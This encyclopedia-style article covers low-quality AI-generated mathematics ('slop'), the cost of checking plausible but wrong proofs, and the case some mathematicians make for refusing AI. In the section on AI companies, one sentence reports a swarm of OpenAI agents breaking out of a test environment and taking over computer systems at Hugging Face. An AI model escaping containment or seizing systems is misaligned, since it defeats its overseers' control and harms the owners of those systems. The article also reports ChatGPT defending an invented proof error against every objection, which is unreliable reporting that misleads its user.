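# Low-quality AI-generated mathematics and the mathematicians who oppose it

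## What counts as low-quality AI-generated mathematics

Low-quality AI-generated mathematics is mathematical writing that people produce with AI systems and release, often in bulk, without adequate checking, explanation or attribution. Its critics call it "AI slop". The problem grew through 2025 and 2026, as AI systems began to produce mathematical papers faster than anyone could read them. Some of the papers contain errors that are hard to see. Many others are correct, and in the autumn of 2026 these included proofs of famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians therefore now also disagree about whether a true theorem is much of a contribution when nobody has explained its proof.

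### What a proof is for

A proof is an argument that shows a statement must be true. The strict version of this idea is about a century old, and *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) credits it to David Hilbert. In this version, a proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ that ends with the theorem. Each statement Aᵢ is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "if Aⱼ, then Aᵢ". Published proofs are almost always written as prose for experts instead, and they leave out whatever the author expects an expert to fill in.

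The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement of principles that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, says that proofs give both certainty that a conclusion is true and an understanding of why. A list like Hilbert's, with a million formal steps, might give complete certainty but no understanding, and much of the quarrel over AI is about that difference.

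A new mathematical result usually appears first as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, mostly on the arXiv server. If its authors submit it to a journal, an editor asks a referee, an expert who is usually unpaid, to check it. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes a five-stage path that continues after publication. Somebody finds a proof, somebody verifies it, somebody writes it up so that others can follow, other mathematicians accept it and use it in their own research, and eventually it enters the textbooks, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Turning a correct but opaque argument into something people understand and can use is usually called digestion. According to Tao, mathematicians only made the first stage, finding proofs, an explicit goal. This was enough because progress on hard problems tended to advance the other stages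 too.

A large language model is an AI system trained to produce text. *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician's article in Scientific American, describes it as, at its core, a predictor of what text comes next. The mathematician would never trust one for a proof they could not verify themselves. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, much as Hilbert's definition demands. A small core program, called the kernel, accepts or rejects each step. Formalisation means rewriting a statement and its proof in such a language, and autoformalisation means using AI to do it.

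### Four complaints

People object to AI-generated mathematics for different reasons. Four complaints recur, and more than one can apply to the same paper.

The simplest kind is a proof that reads like competent work but has a gap or a false step that breaks it. For example, according to DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a widely publicised AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture was invalid, but flaws in the proof checker Lean let it through its kernel. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* estimates that perhaps three quarters of AI proofs are correct, though this is the impression of people who use the tools, not a measurement.

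A proof can also be correct but prove something other than the advertised result. This problem is older than computers. Euler's formula, from 1750, is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a picture frame gives 0. According to DeMillo and Lipton, Euler had simpler solids in mind, and mathematicians needed another hundred years of counterexamples to settle what the theorem was about.

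The same slip is easy to make in formalisation, where a person or a model has to turn an informal conjecture into code. If the code fails to exclude zero or the empty set, a machine may refute in one line a conjecture that nobody made, and the kernel will correctly accept the refutation. Such a formalisation lacks statement fidelity, because the formal statement does not mean the same as the informal one. A related problem affected one of the largest results of 2026, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one, so the machine did not check the proof that people were reading. This criticism concerns the argument and does not dispute the theorem.

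Some low-quality papers contain results that are correct but already known, or that use someone's idea without credit. The Leiden Declaration warns that models trained on published papers frequently fail to cite the work they draw on, and Tao finds that AI-written texts often do not place a result in the earlier literature. Even honest authors can make this mistake. The University of Washington article mentions a lemma (an auxiliary result) that its writers had not known about and that simplified their planned argument. AI users in that position who do not look for the lemma's source may well publish an old theorem as a new one. Sometimes the uncredited idea comes from the AI model itself. In an online thread that Kevin Buzzard started among users of Lean, *Discussion* (2025), Jason Rute recalled meeting a mathematician who had taken the key idea for a thesis problem from a language model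 and did not want to admit it for fear of being looked down on. A disclosure, meaning a statement in the paper of which AI tools the authors used and for what, would have acknowledged the model's contribution, but at the risk of the disapproval the mathematician feared.

The remaining complaint is about results that are new, correct and unexplained. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. It matters because the position of those zeros controls how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean code that he had made with the company's model, Claude. The next day the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts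 had vetted the formal statement beforehand, so statement fidelity was not a concern. But the proof lacks a paper that a person could read. Alpöge had tried to produce one, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that it ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Three months earlier, Tao had written that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that no human could explain.

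### The dispute over the word "slop"

People differ on which of these complaints make a piece of mathematics slop. In the narrow usage, slop is mathematics that looks right but is unreliable. Buzzard's thread opened with a slide by the mathematician Emily Riehl, who proposed holding AI-generated mathematical text to a higher standard than human proofs by asking for formal verification. Timothy Chow, another participant, took Riehl's worry to be a flood of "correct-sounding but incorrect mathematics" and described the proposal as an attempt to limit slop. Chow concluded that an argument's origin should not matter once somebody has properly vetted it. The University of Washington article uses the word in much the same way, for the polished-looking output that sometimes results from an error rate of one in four.

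Others use "slop" far more broadly. *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, an essay urging mathematicians not to prove theorems with language models, applies the word to any mathematics that people generate quickly and release without refining, communicating and understanding it. This includes wrong proofs on social media, as well as correct and important counterexamples that users post there with no intention of writing a paper, leaving other mathematicians to do the remaining work.

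The essay does not name a case, and the best-known candidate fits only in part. In July 2026 Alpöge announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about which polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, was false. Several independent mathematicians have since verified the counterexample, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* described many mathematicians as waiting for the full write-up. On Chow's view a verified counterexample cannot be slop, whereas the dissenter's view makes that depend on whether the write-up ever comes and who has to write it.

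Physics World reports that the mathematician David Bessis calls autoformalisation slop, at least as certain firms practise it, even though its output is designed to be checked by a machine. DeMillo and Lipton, two computer scientists who have argued since 1979 that proof is a social process, hold that an unreadable machine artefact does not function as a proof. This seems too strong. If a machine produced a correct but unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people would know that the hypothesis is true, whatever else the proof lacked.

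The advantage of the narrow usage is that people can settle a disputed case by checking the proof. Under the broad usage, slop depends on how somebody behaved, so a theorem could stop being slop once someone else explains it. But the broad usage does describe a real problem, which is that one person creates work and leaves it for someone else to do. A dispute at Caltech shows that checking alone would not satisfy the critics. Students there planned a "Mathathon", a contest in which teams would use AI to attack open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a graduate student's open letter drew several thousand signatures from people who feared, among other things, a slew of mathematical slop. The two sides eventually agreed on a contest to find new proofs of old results, after which some of the teams would have two more months to revise and write up their work with mentors.

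Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, attributes the preference for bare results to mathematicians' own culture, arguing that they have always valued the first proof of a theorem above a nicer proof or a beautiful exposition, and that AI companies merely took this culture to its extreme. DeMillo and Lipton read the history differently, citing the elementary proof of the prime number theorem by Erdős and Selberg, which mathematicians celebrated although it came half a century after the first proof.

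### Earlier amateur proofs

Mathematicians have long received unsolicited bad proofs. Tao remarks that supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis regularly reach every mathematician whose email address is public. The American Mathematical Society accepts all reasonable abstracts for talks at its meetings, and DeMillo and Lipton note that it mainly screens out unintelligible papers, elementary "proofs" of Fermat's Last Theorem and naive methods for trisecting an angle. Most of these submissions are easy to reject. For example, trisecting an arbitrary angle with ruler and compass is impossible, so mathematicians can reject a claimed method without finding the mistake in it.

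AI has changed the stream of hopeless manuscripts in several ways, most obviously by making them fluent. Tao describes the spelling, grammar and formatting of AI-written mathematics as close to flawless, so readers lose the surface clues that used to give such manuscripts away. Tao also thinks the polish does harm by making routine and difficult steps look equally easy, whereas a reader who saw a human author struggling would know to slow down.

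There is also far more of it. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on a single day in October 2026. By August, the website that collects the problems of Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who posed thousands of them, already held dozens of AI-generated submissions. A substantial number of these had no volunteer expert to vouch for them, and several submitters had said that they were not qualified to judge their own entries. In a controlled test called First Proof, which Tao describes, computing cost tens or hundreds of dollars per problem. DeMillo and Lipton therefore exaggerate when they put the marginal cost of producing such arguments at "exactly zero", but the cost is low enough that it no longer limits the supply much.

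The larger change is that many of the results are right. In the same test, experts refereed four AI systems' answers to ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online, and at least one system earned a passing grade on seven of them. Mathematicians can therefore no longer safely discard such work unread. Before 2026, a mathematician who deleted every unsolicited proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it would have lost almost nothing. Maier (2026) observes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that such claims appear every year and almost all are wrong, but that Alpöge's stood out because its author was a serious number theorist and it came as code that a computer could check. Most AI-generated papers have neither a serious mathematician as author nor a proof that a computer can check.

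### The events of 2025 and 2026

- July 2025: AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as *AI and Math State of the Art* (2026) recounts.
- September 2025: about 60 researchers meet in Leiden for the conference that leads to the Leiden Declaration.
- November 2025: Riehl's proposal starts a debate among Lean users about AI-written proofs.
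- Spring 2026: publicly available models begin to produce valid proofs of minor but useful theorems, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.
- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announces a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes as both simple to explain and deep.
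- 2 June 2026: a working group publishes the Leiden Declaration.
- 19 July 2026: Alpöge posts the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.
- August 2026: the Caltech students announce their Mathathon.
- 8 September 2026: OpenAI announces a Lean-checked proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", which resolves one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).
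- 6 October 2026: OpenAI releases its 722 manuscripts.
- 20 November 2026: Alpöge releases the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean community certifies a day later.

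## Why a plausible but wrong proof is costly to check

The Lean community could certify Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day because a computer did the checking. Most AI-generated papers are written in prose, so a person has to check them. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents that works alongside a mathematician, such a system can generate a 20-page attempt at a proof in minutes, while an expert may take days to verify it. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) likewise describes verification as the step that now requires the most effort.

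Slow checking is a bigger problem because readers cannot recognise a plausible but wrong proof on the first page, the way they can recognise a bad paper that claims to trisect the angle.

### One false step

A proof fails if any step fails. Arguments in analytic number theory run to scores of pages and combine many lemmas, each of which holds only under particular conditions. Kontorovich (2025) points out in *The Shape of Math To Come* that one wrong minus sign in the middle can invalidate the main theorem. Kontorovich also calculates that if a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting a 1,000-step argument right is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

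Models have since produced many long and correct proofs, so their real accuracy per step must be far higher. To have an even chance of getting 1,000 steps right, a model needs to be about 99.93% accurate on each one. But the more accurate the model, the more correct steps a reader looking for a mistake has to work through before reaching a false one.

A reader who has found no error in a proof after a week cannot safely stop, because they cannot tell whether the proof is right or they read it carelessly. Liu and two colleagues met this problem with an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve independent rounds of checking by leading AI models found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, a checking system from Liu's own group, then found an error that affected the argument in three places.

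The mistake can also be in a definition, before the argument starts. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the full account of the controlled test that Tao describes, includes a submission about proper proximality, a property of certain algebras of operators. The AI system had invented a wrong definition of the property and cited a paper that appeared before the property had been defined in the problem's setting. A referee concluded that the strategy had nothing to do with the question. Someone who checked only whether each line followed from the one before could have missed the wrong definition.

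### A mistake about integrals

In *The AI Research Assistant*, Bui-Thanh (2026) describes a small example of a false step. Bui-Thanh, an engineer, was using Claude and ChatGPT to study rules that estimate an integral from a function f's behavior at the two ends of an interval. The aim was to bound the error of such a rule in terms of the second derivative f″, which measures how sharply the graph of f bends. At one point the AI made the legitimate assumption that f″ has constant sign, so that the graph always bends the same way. It then derived an excellent error bound, but the derivation worked only if f″ was constant, an assumption it never stated. Bui-Thanh found the result convincing at first glance and discovered the error only after checking the details.

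The damage is easiest to see with a simpler rule than Bui-Thanh's. The trapezoidal rule on the interval from 0 to 1 replaces the curve by a straight line between its endpoints, and so estimates the integral as (f(0) + f(1))/2. The amount by which it overshoots is

E = ½ ∫₀¹ x(1 − x) f″(x) dx.

If f″ is a constant c, it comes out of the integral and E = c/12. For f(x) = x⁴, the true integral is 0.2 and the rule gives 0.5, so the error is 0.3. Here f″(x) = 12x², which is never negative, so the assumption of constant sign holds. But f″ rises from 0 to 12 across the interval, so treating it as constant can give any error from 0 to 1, depending on the value chosen. The constant sign implies only that the rule does not give too small an answer.

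A referee in a hurry could test the claim on the two simplest curves, x² and x³, and miss the mistake. For f(x) = x², f″ really is constant, so the false argument gives the correct error of 1/6. For f(x) = x³, using the value of f″ at the midpoint also gives the correct error, 1/4, because of a symmetry in the formula. For f(x) = x⁴, the midpoint value gives 0.25 instead of 0.3.

Bui-Thanh's own rule also uses the slopes at the endpoints, and there the same mistake is worse. The error is again an integral of f″ times a weight, but this weight averages to zero, so the rule would be exact if f″ were constant. For x⁴ the actual error is 1/30. The AI had noticed that the weight averages to zero, and Bui-Thanh correctly used this fact to prove a better bound. Since adding a constant to f″ does not change the error, one can first subtract the midpoint of its range, which halves the bound for x³.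 The same collaboration thus produced a real improvement and a wrong result that looked just as good until somebody redid the derivation.

### The signs that readers relied on

Experts rarely began by checking every line of an unfamiliar paper. Kontorovich says they looked instead at signs such as the quality of the exposition, whether the author applied techniques in standard ways, how the author handled edge cases, and whether the claims were plausible given known results. These signs also helped unknown authors. For example, Kontorovich says experts could recognise Yitang Zhang's proof about gaps between prime numbers as serious even though Zhang was not well known.

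Some of the signs that made a bad paper easy to spot have now gone. Data & Society, a research institute, describes a conversation between Paul Ginsparg, the founder of arXiv, and his son about the site's rising number of rejections. The son asked a chatbot how to publicize a new theory of the universe. It produced a journal-style abstract, then a complete paper with figures and references in LaTeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians use, and finally instructions for submitting the paper to arXiv.

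Specialists can still spot the errors in many such papers. Karagila, in *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened*, describes several on arXiv with obvious mistakes, but adds that they were obvious to specialists in the same subject. These specialists have the least time to spare.

Other signs remain but have become less reliable. How well a proof is written, for example, is no longer much evidence of whether it is correct. In August 2026 OpenAI released a proof about quantum parallel repetition, a problem in quantum information theory that Henry Yuen had worked on for years. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) complains that the paper explains routine setup at length but introduces its main new idea deep in the text, without comment. If a human had written it that way, Yuen would suspect the author of hiding something. But this paper came with a Lean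 formalisation, and Yuen presumed that the proof was correct.

In a private communication that Kontorovich quotes, Kevin Buzzard admits to feeling much less motivated to read a paper properly when it is partly machine-written. A human author believes that the argument is true, whereas the machine's text comes from "something who believed that what they are writing is plausible". Readers relied on the human author's belief as evidence for the theorem whenever they skimmed a routine lemma, and better writing would not replace that evidence.

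An author's belief in a proof is weak evidence by itself, since people who trisect angles believe in their constructions too. It was stronger evidence when a competent author had spent months with the argument, had tried to break it, and stood to lose their reputation if it failed. Someone who checks a machine's proof with the same care can supply most of that evidence. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) did this in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* for five results about Banach spaces, a class of infinite-dimensional spaces. They found that verifying proofs, rather than generating them, was one of their main bottlenecks. Four of the five proofs were essentially correct as generated, but some steps labeled "immediate" still needed checking. The model produced two quite different proofs of one theorem, and the paper includes only the first because the second had not yet been checked as carefully.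 Buzzard's complaint applies most strongly to text that nobody has read this closely before releasing it.

### Questions and repairs

A referee who is stuck on a step can normally ask the author. In 2020 two authors posted a preprint claiming that the Partition Principle does not imply the axiom of choice. Under the axiom, one can choose an element from each set in any collection of non-empty sets. Under the principle, roughly, one cannot split a set into more parts than it has elements. The set theorist Asaf Karagila recounts in *Flow and the Partition Principle* that he spent two weeks reading the preprint and documented several major gaps. That is a lot of time for one wrong paper written by people, but the authors discussed the objections, acknowledged a fault in one of their definitions and offered a correction.

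The person who posts an AI-generated proof may be unable to do any of this, like the submitters to the Erdős problems website who could not judge their own entries. That person could forward a referee's question to the model, but the answer may be no better than the proof. In January 2026 Karagila asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the mistake in one of Karagila's own theorems, which a journal had accepted and which had no known mistake. ChatGPT claimed to find one and defended the claim against every objection. When Karagila asked neutrally on another day, it answered that the proof seemed to hold up. Newer models are better, but an author who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one still adds nothing by forwarding it.

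After a reader finds an error, the author may send a repaired version, and the reader has to check that too. A repair often changes what a lemma assumes or concludes, so the reader has to recheck every later step that uses the lemma. Bui-Thanh, for example, checked three AI proofs of a symmetry between two sets of coefficients. The first assumed the symmetry it was supposed to prove, and the second assumed another symmetry that does not hold in general. The third was correct, but only after Bui-Thanh had told the AI which two formulas to combine.

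Liu describes a longer cycle of review and repair for a proof of a conjecture in representation theory. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, a second AI tool reviewed it, and OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found no errors. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the repaired proof.

Humans also repair proofs slowly. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* describes a mathematician who needed another year to fix a proof that people had believed complete. In that case the mathematician did the extra work, whereas a person with a chatbot can return a new version the same afternoon, and the reader has to check the proof again from the start. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) argues that people who report machine-made results have done much less work than other authors and should therefore face a higher burden of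 proof.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented but not unreasonable. Suppose 100 manuscripts arrive, 20 of them are correct, and an expert needs 15 hours to check each one. Checking them all takes 1,500 hours, or 75 hours for each correct result. Now suppose a screen, perhaps an AI reviewer, removes 90% of the wrong papers and mistakenly removes 5% of the right ones. That leaves 8 wrong papers and 19 right ones, which take 405 hours to check. The table compares this with what happens when the models improve so that 90 of every 100 papers are correct, and then when ten times as many papers arrive.

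| Illustrative case | Papers to read | Hours of reading | Share wrong | Hours per correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 correct, no screen | 100 | 1,500 | 80% | 75 |
| 20 of 100 correct, screened | 27 | 405 | 30% | 21 |
| 90 of 100 correct, screened | about 87 | about 1,300 | 1% | 15 |
| 900 of 1,000 correct, screened | 865 | about 13,000 | 1% | 15 |

Better models produce a larger share of correct papers, so each correct result takes less time to find and check, but the total reading time does not fall. With the same screen it more than triples, because a screen saves time only on the papers it rejects, and fewer papers now deserve rejection. Checking a wrong paper may take less time than checking a right one, since the reader can stop at the first fatal error. If it takes half as long, the first 100 manuscripts take 900 hours to check without a screen, and the better 100 take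 1,425. Accounting for this difference therefore makes the effect of better models on the workload worse.

Real screens so far perform somewhat worse than the invented one. Liu reports tests in which a checking system was allowed to reject at most 5% of correct solutions. The best version of OSVerify rejected about 90% of wrong solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university contest, but only 62% of wrong solutions to research problems from First Proof. At the 62% rate, the case with 20 correct papers in 100 leaves 49 papers that take about 740 hours to read, and more than 60% of them are wrong. The tests deliberately used weak models, so a screen that runs on the strongest ones may well do better.

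Even if only 1% of papers are wrong, the errors are a problem for someone who wants to build on the results. A paper that uses 50 theorems, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, has about a 40% chance of using at least one false theorem. I think a reader browsing for ideas doesn't need every paper checked, since plenty of published papers already contain errors and mathematicians manage. Kontorovich considers a machine that produces 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct, and would not rely on it, because finding the bad paper means reading all 100. Kontorovich takes this as an argument for formal proof.

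### Who can ignore an unsolicited proof

It may seem that mathematicians could avoid most of this work by deleting what arrives by email. DeMillo and Lipton offer a principle for doing so when they distinguish posting a result from submitting it for the community to vet and digest. If human attention is finite, as they stress, then putting a file online cannot oblige anyone to open it.

Many mathematicians seem to behave this way already. In November 2026, a month after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, Karagila (2026) reported in *Blog posts from 2026* that most of the people Karagila had talked to were in no particular rush to read them. OpenAI had also announced a proof that the Partition Principle does not imply the axiom of choice. Karagila had once spent two weeks on the same claim, and this time declined to read the Lean proof. Even so, three people asked about the announcement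 before Karagila got up, and Karagila wrote two posts in three days to explain the refusal.

A reader who ignores everything also misses more correct results as the models improve. In the worked example, the number missed rises from 20 to 90.

Journal editors and arXiv moderators cannot ignore these papers. An editor has to answer every submission. Rejecting one without a referee is quick, but it depends on surface signs of a bad paper, which fluent text has removed. Otherwise, the editor has to find a volunteer to referee it. Acuaviva and Acuaviva think that referees should not have to clean up unclear AI-generated arguments or find basic gaps that the authors could have found, but an editor often learns that a paper has these problems only after someone has tried to read it. The moderators do not referee papers (Proofs and Prompts, *AI reviews are the new normal*, 2026), but they still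 have to decide which ones to accept.

The keeper of a list of open problems has to mark each one as open or solved. If the keeper accepts a wrong proof, people may stop working on a problem that is still open, but if the keeper delays checking a correct one, somebody may spend a year proving the same theorem again. A doctoral student whose thesis problem turns up in one of these manuscripts can hardly ignore it either, because they need to know whether the problem is still open.

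## The case for keeping AI out of mathematics

A doctoral student loses something when an AI-generated manuscript solves their thesis problem, even if the proof is correct and someone else checks it. Some mathematicians conclude from such losses that the profession should refuse AI. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Max Weinreich (2026) of Baruch College in New York argues for total opposition. Weinreich drafted the essay in late July 2026 and revised it in September. The first draft came soon after an AI system called Danus had written a proof equivalent to one in a paper it had never seen. Weinreich assumes that the technology works and examines the consequences for mathematicians.

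### Writing as a way of understanding

Weinreich argues that mathematicians care more about solving problems than about having the solutions, and offers four pieces of evidence. Seminar organisers invite people to speak about whatever they proved last, important or not. Graduate students mostly choose their own topics. Mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because it was hard enough to motivate a great deal of other research. And a problem's importance often discourages people from competing over it. Similarly, an essay in Boston Review recounts how the Belgian mathematician Stefaan Vaes told Queen Mathilde that mathematicians choose their profession because they like it.

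On this view, a paper shows that its author practised mathematics seriously and came to understand one piece of it completely, which is why departments can sensibly hire people based on their papers. A paper that a model wrote does not show this about the person who signs it. Weinreich therefore expects that the best mathematicians will have to avoid AI to keep demonstrating their value to each other.

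Weinreich argues that people could not simply let machines find the proofs and then digest them, because reading closely or talking at a blackboard cannot replace writing. Weinreich asks readers which mathematics they understand best: what they have refereed, sketched on a napkin, or written up themselves. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at Caltech, extends the argument from writing proofs to finding them. Chu compares present-day mathematics to a living language, which people learn because they expect to speak it. If only machines spoke it, mathematicians would study it as people now study Latin, and people do not learn dead languages very well.

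Most mathematicians would probably recognise this from experience, but neither essay cites a study of how people come to understand proofs. The nearest thing to evidence is Chu's report, in the earlier essay *Mathematicians need to act*, that students at many universities hand in perfect homework, some of it with no human input, and then do extremely badly in written exams. This could be because copying a proof teaches less than finding one, but the students who copy may also be the weaker ones. The four habits are less convincing, because mathematicians also compete hard to be first, as Zibrowius pointed out when tracing the taste for bare results to mathematicians' own culture.

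The certificate argument rests only on the fact that readers can no longer tell from a paper what its author understands. But it doesn't justify opposing all use of AI. Someone who gets a key idea from a model and then spends two months writing out the proof has done the work that Weinreich considers irreplaceable. Objecting to that use of AI requires Chu's stronger claim, that mathematicians must also find the ideas themselves.

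### Readers as messengers

Mathematicians were producing more mathematics than they could absorb before AI arrived. Weinreich notes that many good papers have never been cited and that editors often struggle to find even one referee for excellent work. Tao has proposed giving the people who verify and digest a proof some of the prestige that now goes to whoever finds it first. Weinreich doubts that anyone will want to do this, since checking a flood of AI-generated papers sounds boring, and expects AI companies to offer machine referees instead.

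The essay illustrates the result with an old chess trick. A novice plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and relays each one's moves to the other. The novice is certain to get either a win and a loss or two draws, but nobody would think the win meant anything. Weinreich sees the beginnings of this in the Jacobian counterexample. An AI model found the counterexample, and Tao disclosed that his published digestion of it was also a report of AI-generated thoughts.

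The novice in the chess trick is a good comparison for someone who forwards a proof without following it. The comparison fits Tao's post less well, because a mathematician who reads a clear explanation of the counterexample may come to understand it, whoever worked it out first, while the novice learns little or no chess from passing on moves. The trick is therefore more relevant to how much credit the messenger deserves than to whether mathematicians still understand the mathematics.

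### What AI companies gain

The ethical argument applies even if AI-written papers do mathematics no harm. Weinreich argues that AI companies are building a dangerous technology and need breakthroughs to distract the public from the danger. Mathematics suits this purpose for several reasons. It takes almost no physical labour, so a machine without a body can do it. The public thinks of it as extremely difficult. Theorems have no immediate monetary value, so a company gives up no profit by publishing them. The companies also already employed mathematicians, who knew which results carry prestige.

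The claim that AI companies chose mathematics for publicity is an inference from their incentives, and Weinreich quotes no company saying so. It is much easier to accept that the theorems do bring publicity, because old friends wrote to Weinreich about the unit distance problem.

Weinreich suspects that any experiment with large swarms of unsupervised agents is unsafe, even one meant only to find theorems, and cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and took over computer systems at Hugging Face. If AI causes a disaster, the public will judge mathematicians by whose money they took. The essay's examples include First Proof, the test of AI systems on research problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paid for it, and their donations went towards research grants for the referees who graded their products. That is a conflict of interest, though the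 referees failed every system on some of the problems.

If this argument is right, the quality of the mathematics hardly matters. Chu writes in *The AI dissenter viewpoint* that a more important theorem does more harm, because the company gains more from it. A correct AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis would then do more harm than a bad preprint. But the argument gives mathematicians who think AI companies do more good than harm no reason to avoid AI. Even a mathematician who shares the fear might run a freely downloadable model on a university's own computers. This would benefit the companies less, although companies train most of those models too.

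Many people who dislike AI in mathematics still regard it as unavoidable. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft vision for the Netherlands, treat AI's place in mathematics as settled and ask only what sort of discipline people should build with it. Weinreich calls the belief that mathematicians must use AI to stay current "determinism" and treats it as a political position that makes mathematicians passive while the companies act. Mathematicians run their own journals and hiring committees, so they can change which work is rewarded. The philosophers Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, deny that language models are a neutral tool that would let mathematicians carry on as before. If they are right, adopting these models is a decision about what mathematics should be, and it is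 reasonable to ask who gets to make it. Whether a refusal would succeed still depends on how many people join it.

### Lazić's principles and the professor's student

At the end of July 2026 Vladimir Lazić, in *Where I stand on AI*, turned refusal into rules for one person's working life. Lazić, a professor at Saarland University in Germany, had signed the Leiden Declaration but thought that in several respects it did not go far enough. The seven principles are, in brief:

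1. Lazić does not use AI in research, and urges coauthors to avoid it as much as possible in joint work.
2. Lazić does not referee papers written by machines, or submit to journals that let machines referee.
3. The same goes for grant proposals.
4. Lazić does not supervise doctoral or postdoctoral researchers who use AI as a substitute for their own work, and does not support hiring academic staff who do.
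5. Teaching is only teaching if humans do it.
6. A person whose only contribution was to type a prompt is not an author, and signing such a paper is "an ultimate violation of good scientific practice".
7. Lazić resists companies that use mathematics to legitimise their business, and also several mathematicians, at least three Fields medallists among them, whom Lazić accuses of trying to destroy the discipline from the inside.

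The rules are stricter for Lazić than for anyone else. The first rule excludes AI from Lazić's research altogether, but the fourth excludes only people who let AI replace their work, so it presumably wouldn't exclude a student who used a model to search the literature.

The sixth principle is the most fully argued. A longer text from mid-August, also titled *Where I Stand on AI* (Lazić, 2026), describes a kind of paper that began to appear on arXiv in May with the label "AI generated, human verified". Somebody asks one or more AI agents to settle a conjecture. After many hours the agents produce a draft, often using methods outside that person's expertise. Another agent formalises it in a proof assistant as insurance, and another writes it up. The person then polishes the text, adds some references and posts it under their own name.

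Lazić asks how this person differs from a professor who posts a doctoral student's solution as sole author. The professor gives the student a problem and receives a written solution some months later. The professor thanks the student, makes cosmetic changes and posts the paper, explaining that the work is "student generated, professor verified" and came out of "conversations with the student".

The two cases differ because the professor took credit from a student who needed it and could have complained, while a model has no career to lose. Lazić foresees this objection and replies that the people who raise it also describe their papers as conversations with AI and happily debate whether AI is sentient. Some of them may be inconsistent, but the reply does not answer objectors who have never said such things.

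A weaker form of the comparison still holds. If the professor had bought the proof from a ghostwriter who was glad of the money and wanted no credit, nobody would have lost anything, but most mathematicians would still say that the professor did not write the paper. There may also be people in the student's position after all, since authors can complain when a model uses their ideas without credit. Chu points out that OpenAI's proof that a nonsofic group exists, which settled a well-known question in group theory, relied heavily on work by Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun, and that press accounts mostly played this down.

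But the professor in the story, like the people Lazić describes, is open about where the work came from. The only remaining objection is to the word "author", and a journal could resolve that by printing "prompted by" or "checked by" instead. The comparison also applies only to people who did nothing but prompt and polish, so it doesn't cover Bui-Thanh, who found the AI's errors and told it which formulas to combine. It is a good argument for a rule about who may sign a paper, but a weak one for keeping AI out of mathematics.

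### The predicted split

Lazić describes two possible futures. In the one Lazić does not expect, every mathematician adopts AI. They produce more manuscripts than anyone can check, proof assistants take over the checking, and people lose the motivation to do research themselves. Professors only teach, students stop coming, universities stop hiring, and in less than ten years no human can describe the state of the art in any branch of mathematics.

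Mathematicians will split into those who refuse to use AI and those who use it, in a future that Lazić believes has already begun. Users who sign even one paper partly produced by AI will lose their reputation, because nobody will believe that they wrote their later work without it. Unable to rejoin those who refuse, they will use AI even more. Their students and postdocs will leave, nobody will read their results, and they will lose interest in mathematics. Those who refuse will ignore AI-generated work and continue to some extent as before, in a smaller profession.

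Lazić also predicts how using AI will affect mathematicians at different career stages. Tenured users will permanently lose their standing among non-users, and other users will care only about their own results. Users with a doctorate but no permanent post will never get tenure unless a tenured user pushes for them. Doctoral students who use AI to generate papers will never get the degree unless their university disregards good research practice.

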